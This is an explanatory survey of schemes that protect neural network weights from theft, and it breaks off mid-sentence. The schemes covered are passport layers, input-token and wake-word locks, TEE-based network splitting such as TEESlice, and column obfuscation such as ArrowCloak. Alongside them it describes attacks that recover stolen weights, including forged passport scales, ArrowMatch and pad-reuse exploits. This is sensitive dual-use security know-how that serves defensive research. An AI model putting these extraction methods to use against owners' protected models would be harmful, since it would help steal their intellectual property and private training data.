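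Fan and colleagues stop storing the scale γ and bias β that a normalisation layer applies to each channel, and compute them from a secret pattern called a passport:

γ = Avg(W ∗ P₁), β = Avg(W ∗ P₂), output = γX + β.

W is the convolutional weights that produce the channel, P₁ and P₂ are the two parts of the passport, ∗ is convolution, Avg averages the result, and X is the channel's ordinary output. Since W appears in the formulas for γ and β, training has to find weights that work with both the images and the passport.

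Suppose a filter has two weights, 0.5 and −0.25, and its passport has a single position, so no averaging is needed. If P₁ is (0.6, −0.4), the scale is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.4. If P₂ is (0.2, 0.8), the bias is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.1. For the inputs 3 and 2, the filter gives X = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the layer outputs 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3. Someone who replaces P₁ with (−0.2, 0.8) gets a scale of −0.3 and an output of −0.4, which a following ReLU turns into 0.

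The signs of the scales also encode a signature. The training loss includes the penalty Σ max(0.1 − γᵢbᵢ, 0), where γᵢ is the scale of channel i and bᵢ is the sign, +1 or −1, that the owner wants it to have. A channel adds nothing to the penalty once its scale has the right sign and is at least 0.1 from zero. Eight channels with the signs − + + + − + − − give the binary number 01110100, which is the ASCII code for "t". A layer with 256 channels can hold 32 letters.

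Fan and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an older image classifier, with the signature "this is an example signature". On CIFAR-10 the network's accuracy was 90.89% with the correct signature and 11.44% with a completely wrong one, compared with 91.12% for an ordinary AlexNet. A garbled version of the correct signature gave between 82% and 83%, so a nearly correct passport gives most of the accuracy.

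Of the three proposed ways to use passports, only one locks the network. In that version, legitimate users receive the passport with the weights and need it for every run, which takes about 10% longer. The other two train the network to work both with and without the passport layers, and the owner keeps the passport private until there is a dispute. A thief who copies one of these networks has a fully working classifier, so these two versions are passive defences.

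In the locked version, every customer has the secret passport, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge the burden of keeping it safe. HPNN instead keeps its key where the user cannot read it. A passport delivered as a file gives no protection against the user of the device, who has both the passport and the weights.

### Forged passports

A thief who has the weights but not the passport can try to learn the two numbers per channel that the network derives from the passport, without guessing the passport itself. In the AlexNet that Fan and colleagues protected with passports on three layers, there are 1,792 of these numbers, out of roughly 2.5 million in the whole network.

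Fan and colleagues tried a version of this attack. They froze the weights, gave the attacker the original training data and searched for replacement scales and biases. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached at most 84% accuracy with AlexNet and 70% with ResNet-18, and they concluded that forgery fails. That conclusion is reasonable for ownership claims, since the true passport gives noticeably better accuracy. However, 84% would be enough for a thief who only wants a working classifier, although a thief with all the training data could simply train a new network.

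Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, got much closer with a tenth of the data or less. They began by observing that scales rarely change sign during training. As a scale approaches zero, the channel's output vanishes, and so does the gradient that would push the scale past zero. The thief starts every scale at 1, but many need to become negative.

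Their solution is to train the scales through a small extra network. It takes all the scales of a layer, C of them, passes them through a narrow hidden layer of C/8 neurons and a simple nonlinear function, expands them back to C numbers and adds these to the originals:

γ″ = W₂ᵀ · LeakyReLU(W₁ᵀγ + b₁) + b₂ + γ.

LeakyReLU is a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of deleting them. Training adjusts the extra network, the scales and the biases but leaves the stolen convolutional weights unchanged. The extra weights give the scales more ways to cross zero. After training, γ″ is a fixed list of numbers, so the thief can keep it and discard the extra network.

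| Network and images | Labelled images | With the true passport | Scales trained directly | Scales trained through the extra network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 90.20% | 83.62% | 88.16% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 90.20% | 64.82% | 84.22% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 75.05% | 70.73% | 73.26% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 75.05% | 53.91% | 70.12% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 10% of the training set | 55.43% | 24.93% | 47.85% |

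On Caltech-256, a harder set of photographs in 256 categories, the attack loses 7.6 points, well over the 2-point gap that Chen and colleagues claim. Elsewhere the attack largely removes the lock. Even plain fine-tuning of the scales brings AlexNet to 83.62% with 5,000 images, while Moser and colleagues got roughly 42% to 75% by training from scratch on as many images. The networks differ, but a thief who reaches 88.16% is clearly benefiting from the stolen weights.

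Chen and colleagues also removed the overlap between the thief's images and the owner's. They trained a ResNet-18 with ten passport layers on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacked it with the other 10,000. The forged version reached 92.17% accuracy, against 93.12% with the true passport. With 2,000 attack images, it reached 85.67%.

The forged scales undermine the ownership test too. Fan and colleagues proposed rejecting any passport that lowers accuracy by more than 3 percentage points on AlexNet or 20 on ResNet-18. Every forgery in the main tests, made with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, passed. The largest loss was about 1.1 points on AlexNet and 2.7 on ResNet-18. On an AlexNet with passports in all five layers, 80% of the forged signs differed from the owner's. An owner whose signs encode a sentence could still present it to a court as evidence, unless the forger trained the replacement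 signs to encode one too.

Fan and colleagues reported that passports survive fine-tuning, but they were testing the signature. They retrained a CIFAR-10 network for other image sets and found nearly all the signs intact. This helps an owner identify a copy later, but it doesn't show whether a thief can replace the missing scales. Chen and colleagues suggest two possible repairs. One is to put passport layers at secret, random places, because the gaps in the file currently reveal where they are. The other is to tie the signature to the values passing through the network instead of to its weights.

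### Tokens in the input

Some owners train a network to answer well only when the user supplies a secret token through the input. The survey by Xue, Zhang and colleagues lists several such designs. In an early one, by Chen and Wu, the network is accurate only on images with a calculated disturbance, which authorised users add by running each image through a module. Other designers train the network on images whose pixels they have shuffled with a secret key.

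*ActiveGuard* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2021) requires the user to submit a single image, once, before using the network. Each authorised user receives an adversarial example, which is an image with small, calculated changes that make the network give a chosen answer with a chosen confidence. The paper calls this image a fingerprint, although it identifies a user and not a model. A well-trained network is nearly always confident, so it is very unlikely to assign an image to class 4 with a confidence of 0.30 by accident. With ten classes and three permitted confidences, the scheme could serve 30 users, and up to 200 if the range from 0.10 to 0.50 were divided more finely.

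An extra layer at the end of the network checks the network's confidence. If the confidence is within 0.01 of a permitted value, the program removes the layer and reloads the normal network. Otherwise the layer replaces the network's answers with random ones. On MNIST, authorised users got 99.15% accuracy and others got 8.92%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 91.46% and 10%. Of 10,000 forged images, between 0.01% and 0.1% passed the check.

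Those results make sense for an online service, the setting Xue, Sun and colleagues describe. If someone steals the file, the lock offers no protection, because the scheme admits a user by deleting the control layer, and a thief can delete it too. The thief then has 91.46% accuracy without training on any images.

*ActiveDaemon* (2024) trains a network to classify images correctly only when they contain a faint pattern of noise. A second network generates this noise, the user's token for that image, from the image and the user's text string. The owner trains the protected network on a mixture of images with and without tokens, so there is no separate layer to delete. Accuracy on unauthorised queries fell by as much as 81%, while authorised users lost less than 1.4%. The tokens are hard to spot and differ from image to image, so an eavesdropper cannot simply copy one. However, a thief who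 has the weights can train them further.

### Locks on language models

With language models, the token can be a phrase. In *Identity Lock* (2025), the owner adds wake words such as "Hey! SylphicMind!" to the start of about 90% of the training prompts and replaces the correct responses to the other 10% with refusals such as "Sorry, I don't know." After fine-tuning on this mixture, the model answers properly only when the prompt opens with the wake words. The scheme helps protect companies that fine-tune a model through another firm's service if someone obtains their access credentials but not the wake words.

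*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) likewise trains a model on prompts with and without a key, and adds secret orthonormal transformations of the numbers passing between the model's layers. These are rotations and reflections, which scramble a list of numbers without losing information, so someone who knows the transformation can reverse it exactly. The model gives a dummy response to prompts without the correct key.

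*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, a system that uses a token to control who sees private data. LOCKET attaches several adapters, each a small set of extra weights, to a language model. A gating module sends prompts with a valid token to the adapter trained on the private material, and all other prompts to an adapter that removes or disguises personal details. With the right token, the model predicts text about as well as one fine-tuned on the raw data. This is a sensible control on a server, but since the gate always picks exactly one adapter, somebody who has copied the whole system can switch on the private one by hand.

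*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) replaces the key in the prompt with a compact description of how to reconfigure a small subset of the model's weights. Without the key, the file works as a public model. An authorised user applies the key to get a second model from the same weights. With the key, the model learned a new language, recalled invented facts and won more than 85% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. The public model showed none of these abilities. Unlike with a password, a person typing prompts into the public model cannot stumble on the restricted abilities. However, the weights behind those abilities are still in the file that everyone downloads.

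### Hidden abilities and missing information

The weight file and its key must together contain everything the working network needs. A short phrase or a faint pattern of noise cannot hold the ability to recognise ten kinds of object or write in a new language, so that ability must be in the weights, and the key only determines whether the network uses it. The same is true of HPNN, whose 196-bit key is about 25 bytes, far too little to hold what the ResNet-18 has learned.

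This makes fine-tuning more promising for the thief than it would be for someone starting afresh. To break a token lock, the thief trains the network on ordinary inputs with correct answers until it gives those answers without the token. The network already gives them when the token is present, so training has to change when it does so and can leave most of its skill alone. For a model locked with wake words, the training data would be normal questions and answers, much like the data that taught it to refuse. A few hundred examples might be enough, though that number is a guess. The closest measured case is the forged passports. With 1,000 images, Chen and colleagues recovered 84.22% accuracy out of a possible 90.20%, because the convolutional filters were already good.

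ActiveGuard fine-tuned its networks for 50 passes through the data, but only to test whether an embedded watermark survived. A test of the lock itself would have the thief fine-tune on labelled inputs without tokens, then compare the result with the black-box reference.

An owner can instead remove information from the file. In *CoreLocker* (2024), the owner extracts a subset of the network's weights, which becomes the access key. The owner chooses how much to extract, so the public file can be nearly useless or merely worse than the full model. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) keeps a set of high-impact weights inside a TEE. Owners regularly retrain their models, and updating the whole network would normally require a new key and a new file. This scheme updates only the weights in the key, so the public part stays the same. Extending it to large language models remains future work.

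A thief who steals such a file has to supply the missing values, and can't get them from a token or by changing the input. How hard this is depends on what the owner took out. NNSplitter also removes information, but only a few hundred original values, all close to one known number. CoreLocker reports that its networks resist restoration by fine-tuning and pruning. Weights that matter to many answers are hard to relearn from a small set of examples, unless a public parent model has similar ones.

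## Splitting a network between trusted and untrusted hardware

Some active defences hide a whole part of the network in the TEE instead of a few chosen weights. The TEE computes the hidden part, a GPU computes the rest, and the two exchange intermediate results throughout each run. A thief who copies everything outside the TEE gets a network with pieces missing. Designers try to keep the hidden part small because a TEE is about 30 times slower than a GPU, by the estimate Zhang and colleagues use.

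On the smallest devices, the owner has to split the network. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) puts the secure memory of microcontrollers at tens of kilobytes, far less than even compact networks need. The TEE also has to hold the software that runs the layers hidden inside it, and each switch between trusted and untrusted hardware can stall the processor.

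### Five ways to choose the hidden part

For *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 schemes from 2018 to 2023. They sorted the ten that fitted their setting into five types and tested one of each:

| What the TEE keeps | Scheme tested | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Deep layers, near the output | DarkneTZ | The final classification layer |
| Shallow layers, near the input | Serdab | The first four layers |
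| Large weights | Magnitude | The 1% of weights furthest from zero, and the ReLU steps |
| Random middle layers | SOTER | 20% of the layers; a secret number multiplies the weights of the others |
| Non-linear steps | ShadowNet | All ReLU steps; the GPU gets disguised convolutional filters |

Most of these choices rest on an observation about networks. Magnitude uses the finding that accuracy collapses when noise disturbs a few large weights. DarkneTZ uses the finding that the last layers reveal the most about individual training examples. Serdab's choice is based on the output of shallow layers still resembling the input picture, because Serdab was designed to hide a user's pictures from a cloud server, not to stop the theft of weights.

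*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, classifies NNSplitter with Magnitude but leaves it out of the tests because of the training it requires.

### Filling the gaps from a public model

The thief in these tests controls the device, knows the architecture and has the public parent model. The thief can also get labels from the working network, but for fewer than 1% as many images as the training set contains. The network returns only a label, without its confidence. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 popular Android apps, and all of them returned only labels.

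The thief starts with the public parent model and replaces its weights with the victim model's wherever those are exposed. The thief then fine-tunes the result on the labelled images.

Against DarkneTZ, the thief has very little left to learn. The final layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts images into ten classes has 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million weights and biases, and the thief has all the others. Against Magnitude, the thief has 99% of the weights and fills in the rest from the parent, whose values are probably close. Against ShadowNet, the thief has to undo the disguise first. Zhang and colleagues did this by comparing the filters with those of the public parent, and put more than 95% of them back in the right position.

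They ran the attack on three image classifiers and four sets of images. Averaging the twelve results for each scheme gives these figures:

| Scheme | Thief's accuracy | Share of the gap between the two references closed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection (white-box reference) | 84.2% | 100% |
| Serdab | 78.8% | 91% |
| DarkneTZ | 78.3% | 90% |
| ShadowNet | 78.2% | 90% |
| Magnitude | 76.0% | 86% |
| SOTER | 73.1% | 82% |
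| Whole network in the TEE (black-box reference) | 24.3% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues' summary puts the thief's accuracy at 3.76 to 3.92 times the black-box reference, compared with 4.24 times without protection. Their detailed results include higher figures, 4.03 for Serdab and 4.28 for ShadowNet, although the individual accuracies listed for ShadowNet give about 3.98. Li, Zhang and colleagues added two larger classifiers and got 3.85 to 4.56 times, compared with 4.57 without protection.

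The black-box figures look low, and more careful fine-tuning would probably raise them considerably. That would shrink all the ratios, but it would not make the schemes secure, because a thief who attacks them already gets within 5 to 11 points of the result they would get with the whole network.

The stolen copies also leaked information about the training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses whether a particular example was in the training set, and random guessing is right 50% of the time. The attack was right about 58% of the time against SOTER and 70% against ShadowNet, which did no better than no protection. These victim models had fitted their training images almost perfectly, which makes this kind of attack easier.

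### Private knowledge in every layer

Zhang and colleagues blame the order of the owner's steps. The owner first fine-tunes a public model on private data, which changes weights throughout the network, and only then decides what to hide. All the weights the GPU receives have therefore been trained on the private data. *Amulet* (2025) makes the same point about schemes that shield only some of the layers: the larger, exposed part still contains some of what the network learned.

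An obvious remedy is to hide more of the network. Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the hidden share in the four schemes with an adjustable setting, until the thief did no better than the black-box reference. Depending on the scheme, the TEE then had to do an average of 82% (DarkneTZ) to 95% (SOTER) of the computation. If a TEE is 30 times slower than a GPU, running 82% of the computation in it makes the network about 25 times slower, so the owner may as well hide all of it.

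Results also varied widely around these averages. For AlexNet, hiding deep layers that account for 39% of the computation was enough on one photograph dataset and one face dataset, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 needed the whole network in the TEE. On the face dataset, Magnitude needed 61% of the computation in the TEE for ResNet-18 but 5% for the larger ResNet-34. An owner could find the right setting only by attacking the network at every setting, and would have to repeat this for each new network.

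A defence that passes a test on one network may fail on another. At its recommended setting, Magnitude held the thief to 14.31% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, close to the black-box reference of 12.07%. On a ResNet-18 with the same images, the thief reached 89.92%.

Some later designs still select the important parts of a trained network to protect. *TensorShield* (2025) identifies the blocks of weights that matter most to the network's decisions and either hides them in the TEE or disguises them outside it. Other designs disguise nearly all the exposed weights by shuffling, scaling or masking them, as Zhou, Li and colleagues describe in their review.

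### TEESlice: split first, then train

Zhang and colleagues proposed a scheme of their own, TEESlice, in which the exposed weights never learn from private data. The owner builds the network in four steps:

1. Download a public network, called the backbone, and leave its weights as they are.
2. Add small private layers, called slices, that connect backbone layers less than three apart. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds into, and the network multiplies its output by an importance factor α.
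3. Train the slices and their factors on the private data, with a penalty for complexity as well as for wrong answers.
4. Delete the slices with α below 0.05. Then keep deleting the least important ones and retraining the rest, as long as accuracy stays above 99% of what an ordinary victim model achieves.

The TEE keeps the slices and the backbone's non-linear steps. The GPU handles the backbone's matrix multiplications, which use only weights that anyone can download. Each of the two training stages takes half as long as training an ordinary victim model, so the total time is about the same.

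A scheme that uses a public backbone can lose accuracy if the private part is too simple. An earlier scheme, eNNclave, also left public layers on the GPU but put only the victim model's last layer in the TEE. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, accuracy fell by 34% on average. TEESlice's slices, by contrast, can adjust the backbone's results at many depths.

### Hiding the values that pass between the two sides

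Keeping the slices in the TEE is not enough if the thief can see their inputs and outputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that the thief could then use the algebra that threatens NNSplitter to recover the hidden weights.

TEESlice therefore adds fresh random numbers to each input to the GPU, as ShadowNet does. These numbers are called a one-time pad because the TEE uses them only once. If h is the input, r the pad and p a large prime number, the TEE sends (h + r) mod p, the remainder after dividing h + r by p. The GPU applies the layer g and returns the result, and the TEE subtracts g(r) from it.

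Suppose the layer multiplies by 3, the input is 5, the pad is 9 and p is 17. The GPU receives 5 + 9 = 14, multiplies it by 3 to get 42, and returns the remainder after dividing by 17, which is 8. The TEE has already multiplied the pad by 3 to get 27, which leaves a remainder of 10. It subtracts 10 from 8 to get −2, which is 15 modulo 17, the correct value of 3 × 5. The GPU receives only 14, which reveals nothing about the input because every input from 0 to 16 is equally likely to produce it.

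The subtraction works because the layer is linear. A ReLU step is not linear, so those steps stay in the TEE.

A thief could also alter the GPU's answers and watch how the TEE responds. TEESlice guards against this with Freivalds' algorithm, a quick random check on matrix multiplication. For a layer with weights W, the TEE picks a random vector s and calculates Ws in advance. When the GPU returns an answer y for an input h, the TEE checks whether y·s equals h·(Ws). For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this check takes 2,000 multiplications instead of the million needed to repeat the calculation.

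### How well TEESlice works, and what it costs

In the twelve tests that broke the other schemes, the thief averaged 29.1% against TEESlice, compared with a black-box reference of 24.3%. The difference is probably due more to the choice of starting model than to leaked knowledge. The thief started from TEESlice's architecture with its public ResNet-18 weights, which a black-box attacker could also use. Zhang and colleagues then varied the number of labelled images from 50 to 30,000 and found no significant difference between TEESlice and hiding the whole network. The design is a stronger reason for confidence than these results, because the exposed weights contain nothing private.

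TEESlice ran an average of 4.95% of the computation in the trusted execution environment. The four adjustable schemes needed to run 82% to 95% there for the same protection against theft, well over ten times as much.

On a desktop computer with an Intel SGX processor, TEESlice classified 41 to 86 images per second. The same machine classified 1.55 to 7.67 with the whole network in the TEE and 103 to 495 with the whole network on the GPU. On average, TEESlice was 18.37 times as fast as the TEE alone. The GPU's work took 3% of the running time, the slices 40%, data transfer 36% and the non-linear steps 21%, so a faster GPU would hardly help.

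Zhang and colleagues report no loss of accuracy, which is true on average but not in every case. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 dropped from 79.94% to 76.79%, and in the extended study a ResNet-34 dropped from 81.00% to 76.53%. Both losses are larger than the 1% the pruning step is supposed to allow. The backbone in all these tests was a ResNet-18, which may be too small to match the ResNet-34.

### The supply of pads

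These speeds don't include the time spent preparing the pads. To undo a pad, the TEE needs its effect g(r), which takes as much work to calculate as running the layer. TEESlice does this calculation in the TEE's idle time or on the owner's servers. Reviewers of the original paper worried that a device in heavy use would run out of pads. Zhang and colleagues replied that the device could request a new batch when fewer than 5% were left, which requires a connection to the owner.

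For language models the quantities are large. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) analyse one large matrix that appears in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B. The effect of one pad on this matrix is 4,096 numbers, or 16 kilobytes. Fresh pads for the matrix in every layer therefore need about half a megabyte per token, or about 500 megabytes for a 1,000-token answer. TEESlice would need more, because it pads all the backbone's matrix multiplications.

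Saini and colleagues also tested having the TEE prepare fresh pads as it goes. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds, compared with 3.61 seconds for a shortcut in which the TEE stores a few pads with their effects and mixes them in random proportions.

The shortcut is insecure because every mixture of, say, ten stored pads is a combination of the same ten lists of numbers, however random the proportions. An attacker who collects slightly more than ten samples can work out which combinations are possible and filter them out of everything the TEE sends. In simulations of a scheme that shuffles its weights and uses such pads, Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama-3-8B in about six minutes.

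TEESlice never reuses a pad, so the attack does not work on the published design. A company that reused pads to save time would probably expose the values around the slices, and with them the slices' weights.

### Slices for language models

For language models, Li, Zhang and colleagues use LoRA adapters as the slices. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a pair of thin matrices beside selected layers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. The importance factors are hard to train in a large model, so the researchers rank adapters by the sum of the absolute values of their weights and remove those with the smallest sums.

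Attention is harder to move to the GPU. This is the step in which the model works out how strongly each token relates to the others, and it multiplies two quantities, x and y, that both depend on the user's prompt. With pads r and s, the GPU would compute

(x + r)(y + s) = xy + xs + ry + rs.

Only rs is known in advance. To recover xy, the TEE would have to calculate xs and ry during the run, which is more work than computing xy itself.

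Li, Zhang and colleagues replace some attention steps with a linear version, in which fixed weights multiply the prompt-dependent values. Pads work on this version, but it is less accurate. The model therefore blends the two during training, and a penalty on the share of ordinary attention in each layer pushes it towards the linear version. After training, the layers where that share is small switch completely to the linear version. The replacement steps have their own weights, and if these learn from private data and then run on the GPU, this again exposes some private knowledge. Training them on public data would avoid this.

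Zhang and colleagues tested the original TEESlice on BART, an older language model, using three text tasks. The thief averaged 55.49%, compared with 56.05% for the black-box reference and 81.46% with no protection. BART is small by current standards, so the test gives little idea of the overhead for a model with billions of weights.

### Who can use it

TEESlice suits owners who start from a public model and control the training. An owner who has already fine-tuned a network in the ordinary way has to train again. An owner who trained a large model from scratch has no public backbone to use, and putting a private backbone on the GPU would expose most of the model's value.

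*LoREnc* (2026) is an attempt to cover that last case. It protects a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) and its LoRA adapters without retraining. It has to hide far more than TEESlice does because the base model is also secret.

### Shielding only the adapters

Most recent work of this kind assumes a public language model with private adapters. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a server to which several firms contribute specialist knowledge, such as legal procedures. Each firm trains an adapter on its own machines, prunes it, checks that its own TEE is genuine and loads the adapter into it. The server's GPU runs the shared model and calls the TEEs when it needs them. A firm can withdraw its knowledge by destroying its TEE, which it couldn't do if the knowledge were mixed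 into the shared weights.

With GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B, this system matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning and ran 8.1 to 11.9 times faster than a TEE alone. Its security depends on what the server's operator can see. Cai and colleagues protect the TEE's replies against tampering, but that alone would not hide what the replies contain. Because a LoRA adapter is linear, an operator who could read the replies could use the same algebra against it.

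In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the traffic by shielding only some adapters. They add random noise during training and use reinforcement learning to rank the adapters by how much each helps a thief. The TEE keeps the sensitive ones in compressed form, and the GPU runs the others. The thief's copy was about 39% accurate, the same as when the TEE held every adapter. The system responded two to three times faster than earlier split schemes and used a quarter as much TEE memory.

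However, AegisGuard gives up part of TEESlice's protection, because the adapters it leaves on the GPU have learned from private data, whereas TEESlice's backbone contains only public weights. AegisGuard's protection therefore depends on the ranking being right, much as it did for DarkneTZ and Magnitude. The 39% result shows that the ranking held against the attacks Wang and colleagues ran, but a better attack might extract more from the exposed adapters.

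*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) hides more than the adapters. Its TEE also computes the attention steps and the large matrix multiplications that follow them. On a version of Llama 2 cut down to four layers, the system produced 8.44 tokens per second, compared with 1.81 for the TEE alone and 17.40 for the GPU alone. The paper's abstract puts the non-linear steps in the TEE, but its detailed plan puts them on the GPU.

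The theft test in *SecureInfer* is weak evidence that the split protects the model, because the thief trains an imitation on the model's answers and never uses the exposed weights. Nayan and colleagues also randomly altered the answers, which would hinder such a thief wherever the weights were stored. A test of the split would give the thief the part of the model on the GPU and the public model it was built from, as Zhang and colleagues did.

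## ArrowCloak: disguised weights computed on an untrusted GPU

TEESlice keeps every private weight inside the TEE, but the owner has to train the model in a special way. Other split schemes work with a model the owner has already fine-tuned and send its private weights to the GPU in disguised form. As in NNSplitter, the GPU computes with obfuscated weights and the TEE corrects the results, but the changes cover whole weight matrices instead of a few hundred weights.

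The disguise is useful only if the TEE can undo it much faster than it could do the multiplication itself. BERT-Base, a small language model common in these experiments, represents each token as 768 numbers, so multiplying one token by a square weight matrix takes 768 × 768 = 589,824 multiplications. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the matrix well, but to remove their effect, the TEE would have to multiply the input by the full matrix of random numbers, which takes just as many multiplications. Designers have therefore looked for disguises that the TEE can undo with a few thousand multiplications per token.

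### Shuffling and rescaling the columns

A layer with weight matrix W takes an input X, with one row per token, and outputs XW. If W has columns w₁, …, wₙ, column i of the output is Xwᵢ, which doesn't depend on any other column of W, so the TEE can undo changes to whole columns one at a time.

Two such changes are common. A permutation Π puts the columns in a secret order, and a scaling D multiplies each column i by a secret number dᵢ. If W_obf stands for the obfuscated weights and Y_obf = XW_obf for the GPU's answer, the TEE recovers the true output like this:

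W_obf = WΠ, so XW = Y_obf Π⁻¹

W_obf = WD, so XW = Y_obf D⁻¹

Π⁻¹ puts the output columns back in order, which takes no arithmetic, and D⁻¹ divides each output column i by dᵢ.

Suppose the columns are (3, 4) and (1, 0), and the TEE multiplies them by 2 and 5 and then swaps them. The GPU holds (5, 0) and (6, 8). For the input (1, 1) it returns 5 and 14. The TEE swaps the answers back and divides by 2 and 5 to get the correct outputs, 7 and 1.

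TransLinkGuard (2024) shuffles the columns of a weight matrix, SOTER rescales them, and ShadowNet does both. A thief can't undo a shuffle by trial and error, because the number of ways to order 768 columns has more than 1,800 digits.

But neither change affects a column's direction. A column of weights is a list of numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow with a length and a direction. The cosine similarity of two arrows x and y measures how closely their directions agree:

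cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|),

where |x| is the length of x. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Multiplying x by a positive number d multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by d, so the similarity stays the same. Shuffling moves an arrow to another place in the list without altering it. In the example, the GPU's column (6, 8) points exactly where the private column (3, 4) does.

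### ArrowMatch: finding each column in the public parent

In August 2025, *Game of Arrows*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, showed that a thief who has the public parent model needs little more than these directions. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, because the private model has to keep its parent's general abilities, so each private column points almost the same way as the public column it came from. Across three models and four datasets, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between a private column and its public original averaged 0.0006. The distance to the next closest public column averaged 0.80, and to a random one 0.995.

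The ArrowMatch attack recovers the secret order by pairing each exposed column with the closest column in the same layer of the public parent. The thief then gives each exposed column the same length as its public partner, which roughly undoes the scaling. Finally, the thief fine-tunes the rebuilt model on labelled examples, amounting to less than 1% of the original training data, to correct the remaining errors in length.

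Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on twelve combinations of model and task, with the language models BERT-Base, GPT2-Base and GPT2-XL and the image classifier ViT-Base. On the three smaller models, where they checked each step, the attack put at least 99.98% of the columns in the right place and matched their lengths to better than 98%.

Some designers of these disguises had tested them by fine-tuning the obfuscated weights as they stood. Wang and colleagues repeated that test, and the thief did little better than guess. With ArrowMatch, the thief reached 1.67 times the black-box reference on average, compared with 1.70 times when the owner used no protection at all. The averages of the twelve accuracies show how little the disguises achieved:

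| Scheme | Disguise | Thief's accuracy | Share of the gap between the two references closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection (white-box reference) | None | 90.1% | 100% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffled columns | 89.1% | 97% |
| Tempo | Shuffled and rescaled columns | 89.0% | 97% |
| ShadowNet | Shuffled and rescaled columns | 88.9% | 97% |
| SOTER | Rescaled weights, with 20% of them in the TEE | 88.3% | 95% |
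| TSQP | Rescaled weights, trained to differ from the parent | 87.4% | 92% |
| Whole model in the TEE (black-box reference) | Not exposed | 55.5% | 0% |

TSQP addresses the cause of the problem by adding a penalty during training that pushes the private weights away from the public ones. It hindered the thief most, but a strong penalty lowers the model's accuracy, so the weights cannot move far. The attack also worked on models the owner had fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, where it reached between 1.66 and 1.70 times the black-box reference, compared with 1.75 times with no protection.

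### Adding one shared vector to every column

A better disguise has to change the columns' directions as well as scale and reorder them. GroupCover, an earlier scheme, does this by mixing columns together in groups, but the TEE then has to multiply by large matrices to separate them. Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column and takes much less computation.

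The owner first builds the vector v by adding up multiples of the private columns:

v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ.

Each column wᵢ then becomes pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv, and a permutation shuffles the results. The secret consists of the numbers kᵢ, pᵢ and qᵢ and the order of the columns. In matrix form, the GPU receives

W_obf = (WD₁ + vqᵀ)Π,

where D₁ is the scaling by the numbers pᵢ and vqᵀ is a matrix whose i-th column is qᵢv. This matrix is a mask, since the owner adds it to the weights and the TEE later subtracts its effect.

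The subtraction is cheap because every column of the mask is a multiple of v. Once the TEE has put the GPU's answers back in order, the answer for column i is yᵢ = pᵢ(Xwᵢ) + qᵢ(Xv). The TEE calculates Xv once for the whole layer and recovers each output column from

Xwᵢ = (yᵢ − qᵢ·Xv) / pᵢ.

Suppose a private column is (1, 2, 0, 0), v is (3, 3, 3, 1), p is 2 and q is 5. The GPU holds 2 × (1, 2, 0, 0) + 5 × (3, 3, 3, 1) = (17, 19, 15, 5). For the input (1, 1, 0, 0), it returns 17 + 19 = 36. The TEE multiplies the same input by v to get 6, then computes (36 − 5 × 6) / 2 = 3. The private column gives the same result, 1 + 2 = 3. For a square layer of BERT-Base, the correction takes about 2,300 multiplications per token, compared with 589,824 to compute the layer itself.

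Like TEESlice, ArrowCloak hides the inputs with one-time pads and checks the GPU's answers with Freivalds' algorithm.

For attention, where pads add too much overhead, Wang and colleagues use the same method as for the weights to disguise the two quantities that the GPU multiplies. The TEE scales the rows of each, adds multiples of a random vector and shuffles the result. The unwanted terms in the GPU's answer then involve only a matrix multiplied by a single vector, so the TEE can calculate and subtract them quickly.

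### How ArrowCloak performed in its designers' tests

With ArrowCloak in place, ArrowMatch averaged 60.0% accuracy over the same twelve combinations. It closed about 13% of the gap between the two references, compared with at least 92% against the older schemes. In Wang and colleagues' ratios, the thief reached 1.10 times the black-box reference, or 1.01 times when the owner had fine-tuned with LoRA. The result held as the thief's share of the training data rose from 1% to 50%. The cosine distance between an exposed column and its public original rose to about 0.90, close to the distance of nearly 1 between unrelated columns.

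This is good evidence that ArrowCloak stops ArrowMatch, but much weaker evidence that the weights are safe, because Wang and colleagues reran the attack without adapting it to the new disguise. ArrowMatch does not try to remove v, which is the first thing a thief who had read the paper would try.

They also measured the speed on a desktop computer with an Intel SGX processor and an older graphics card. The time for one input was:

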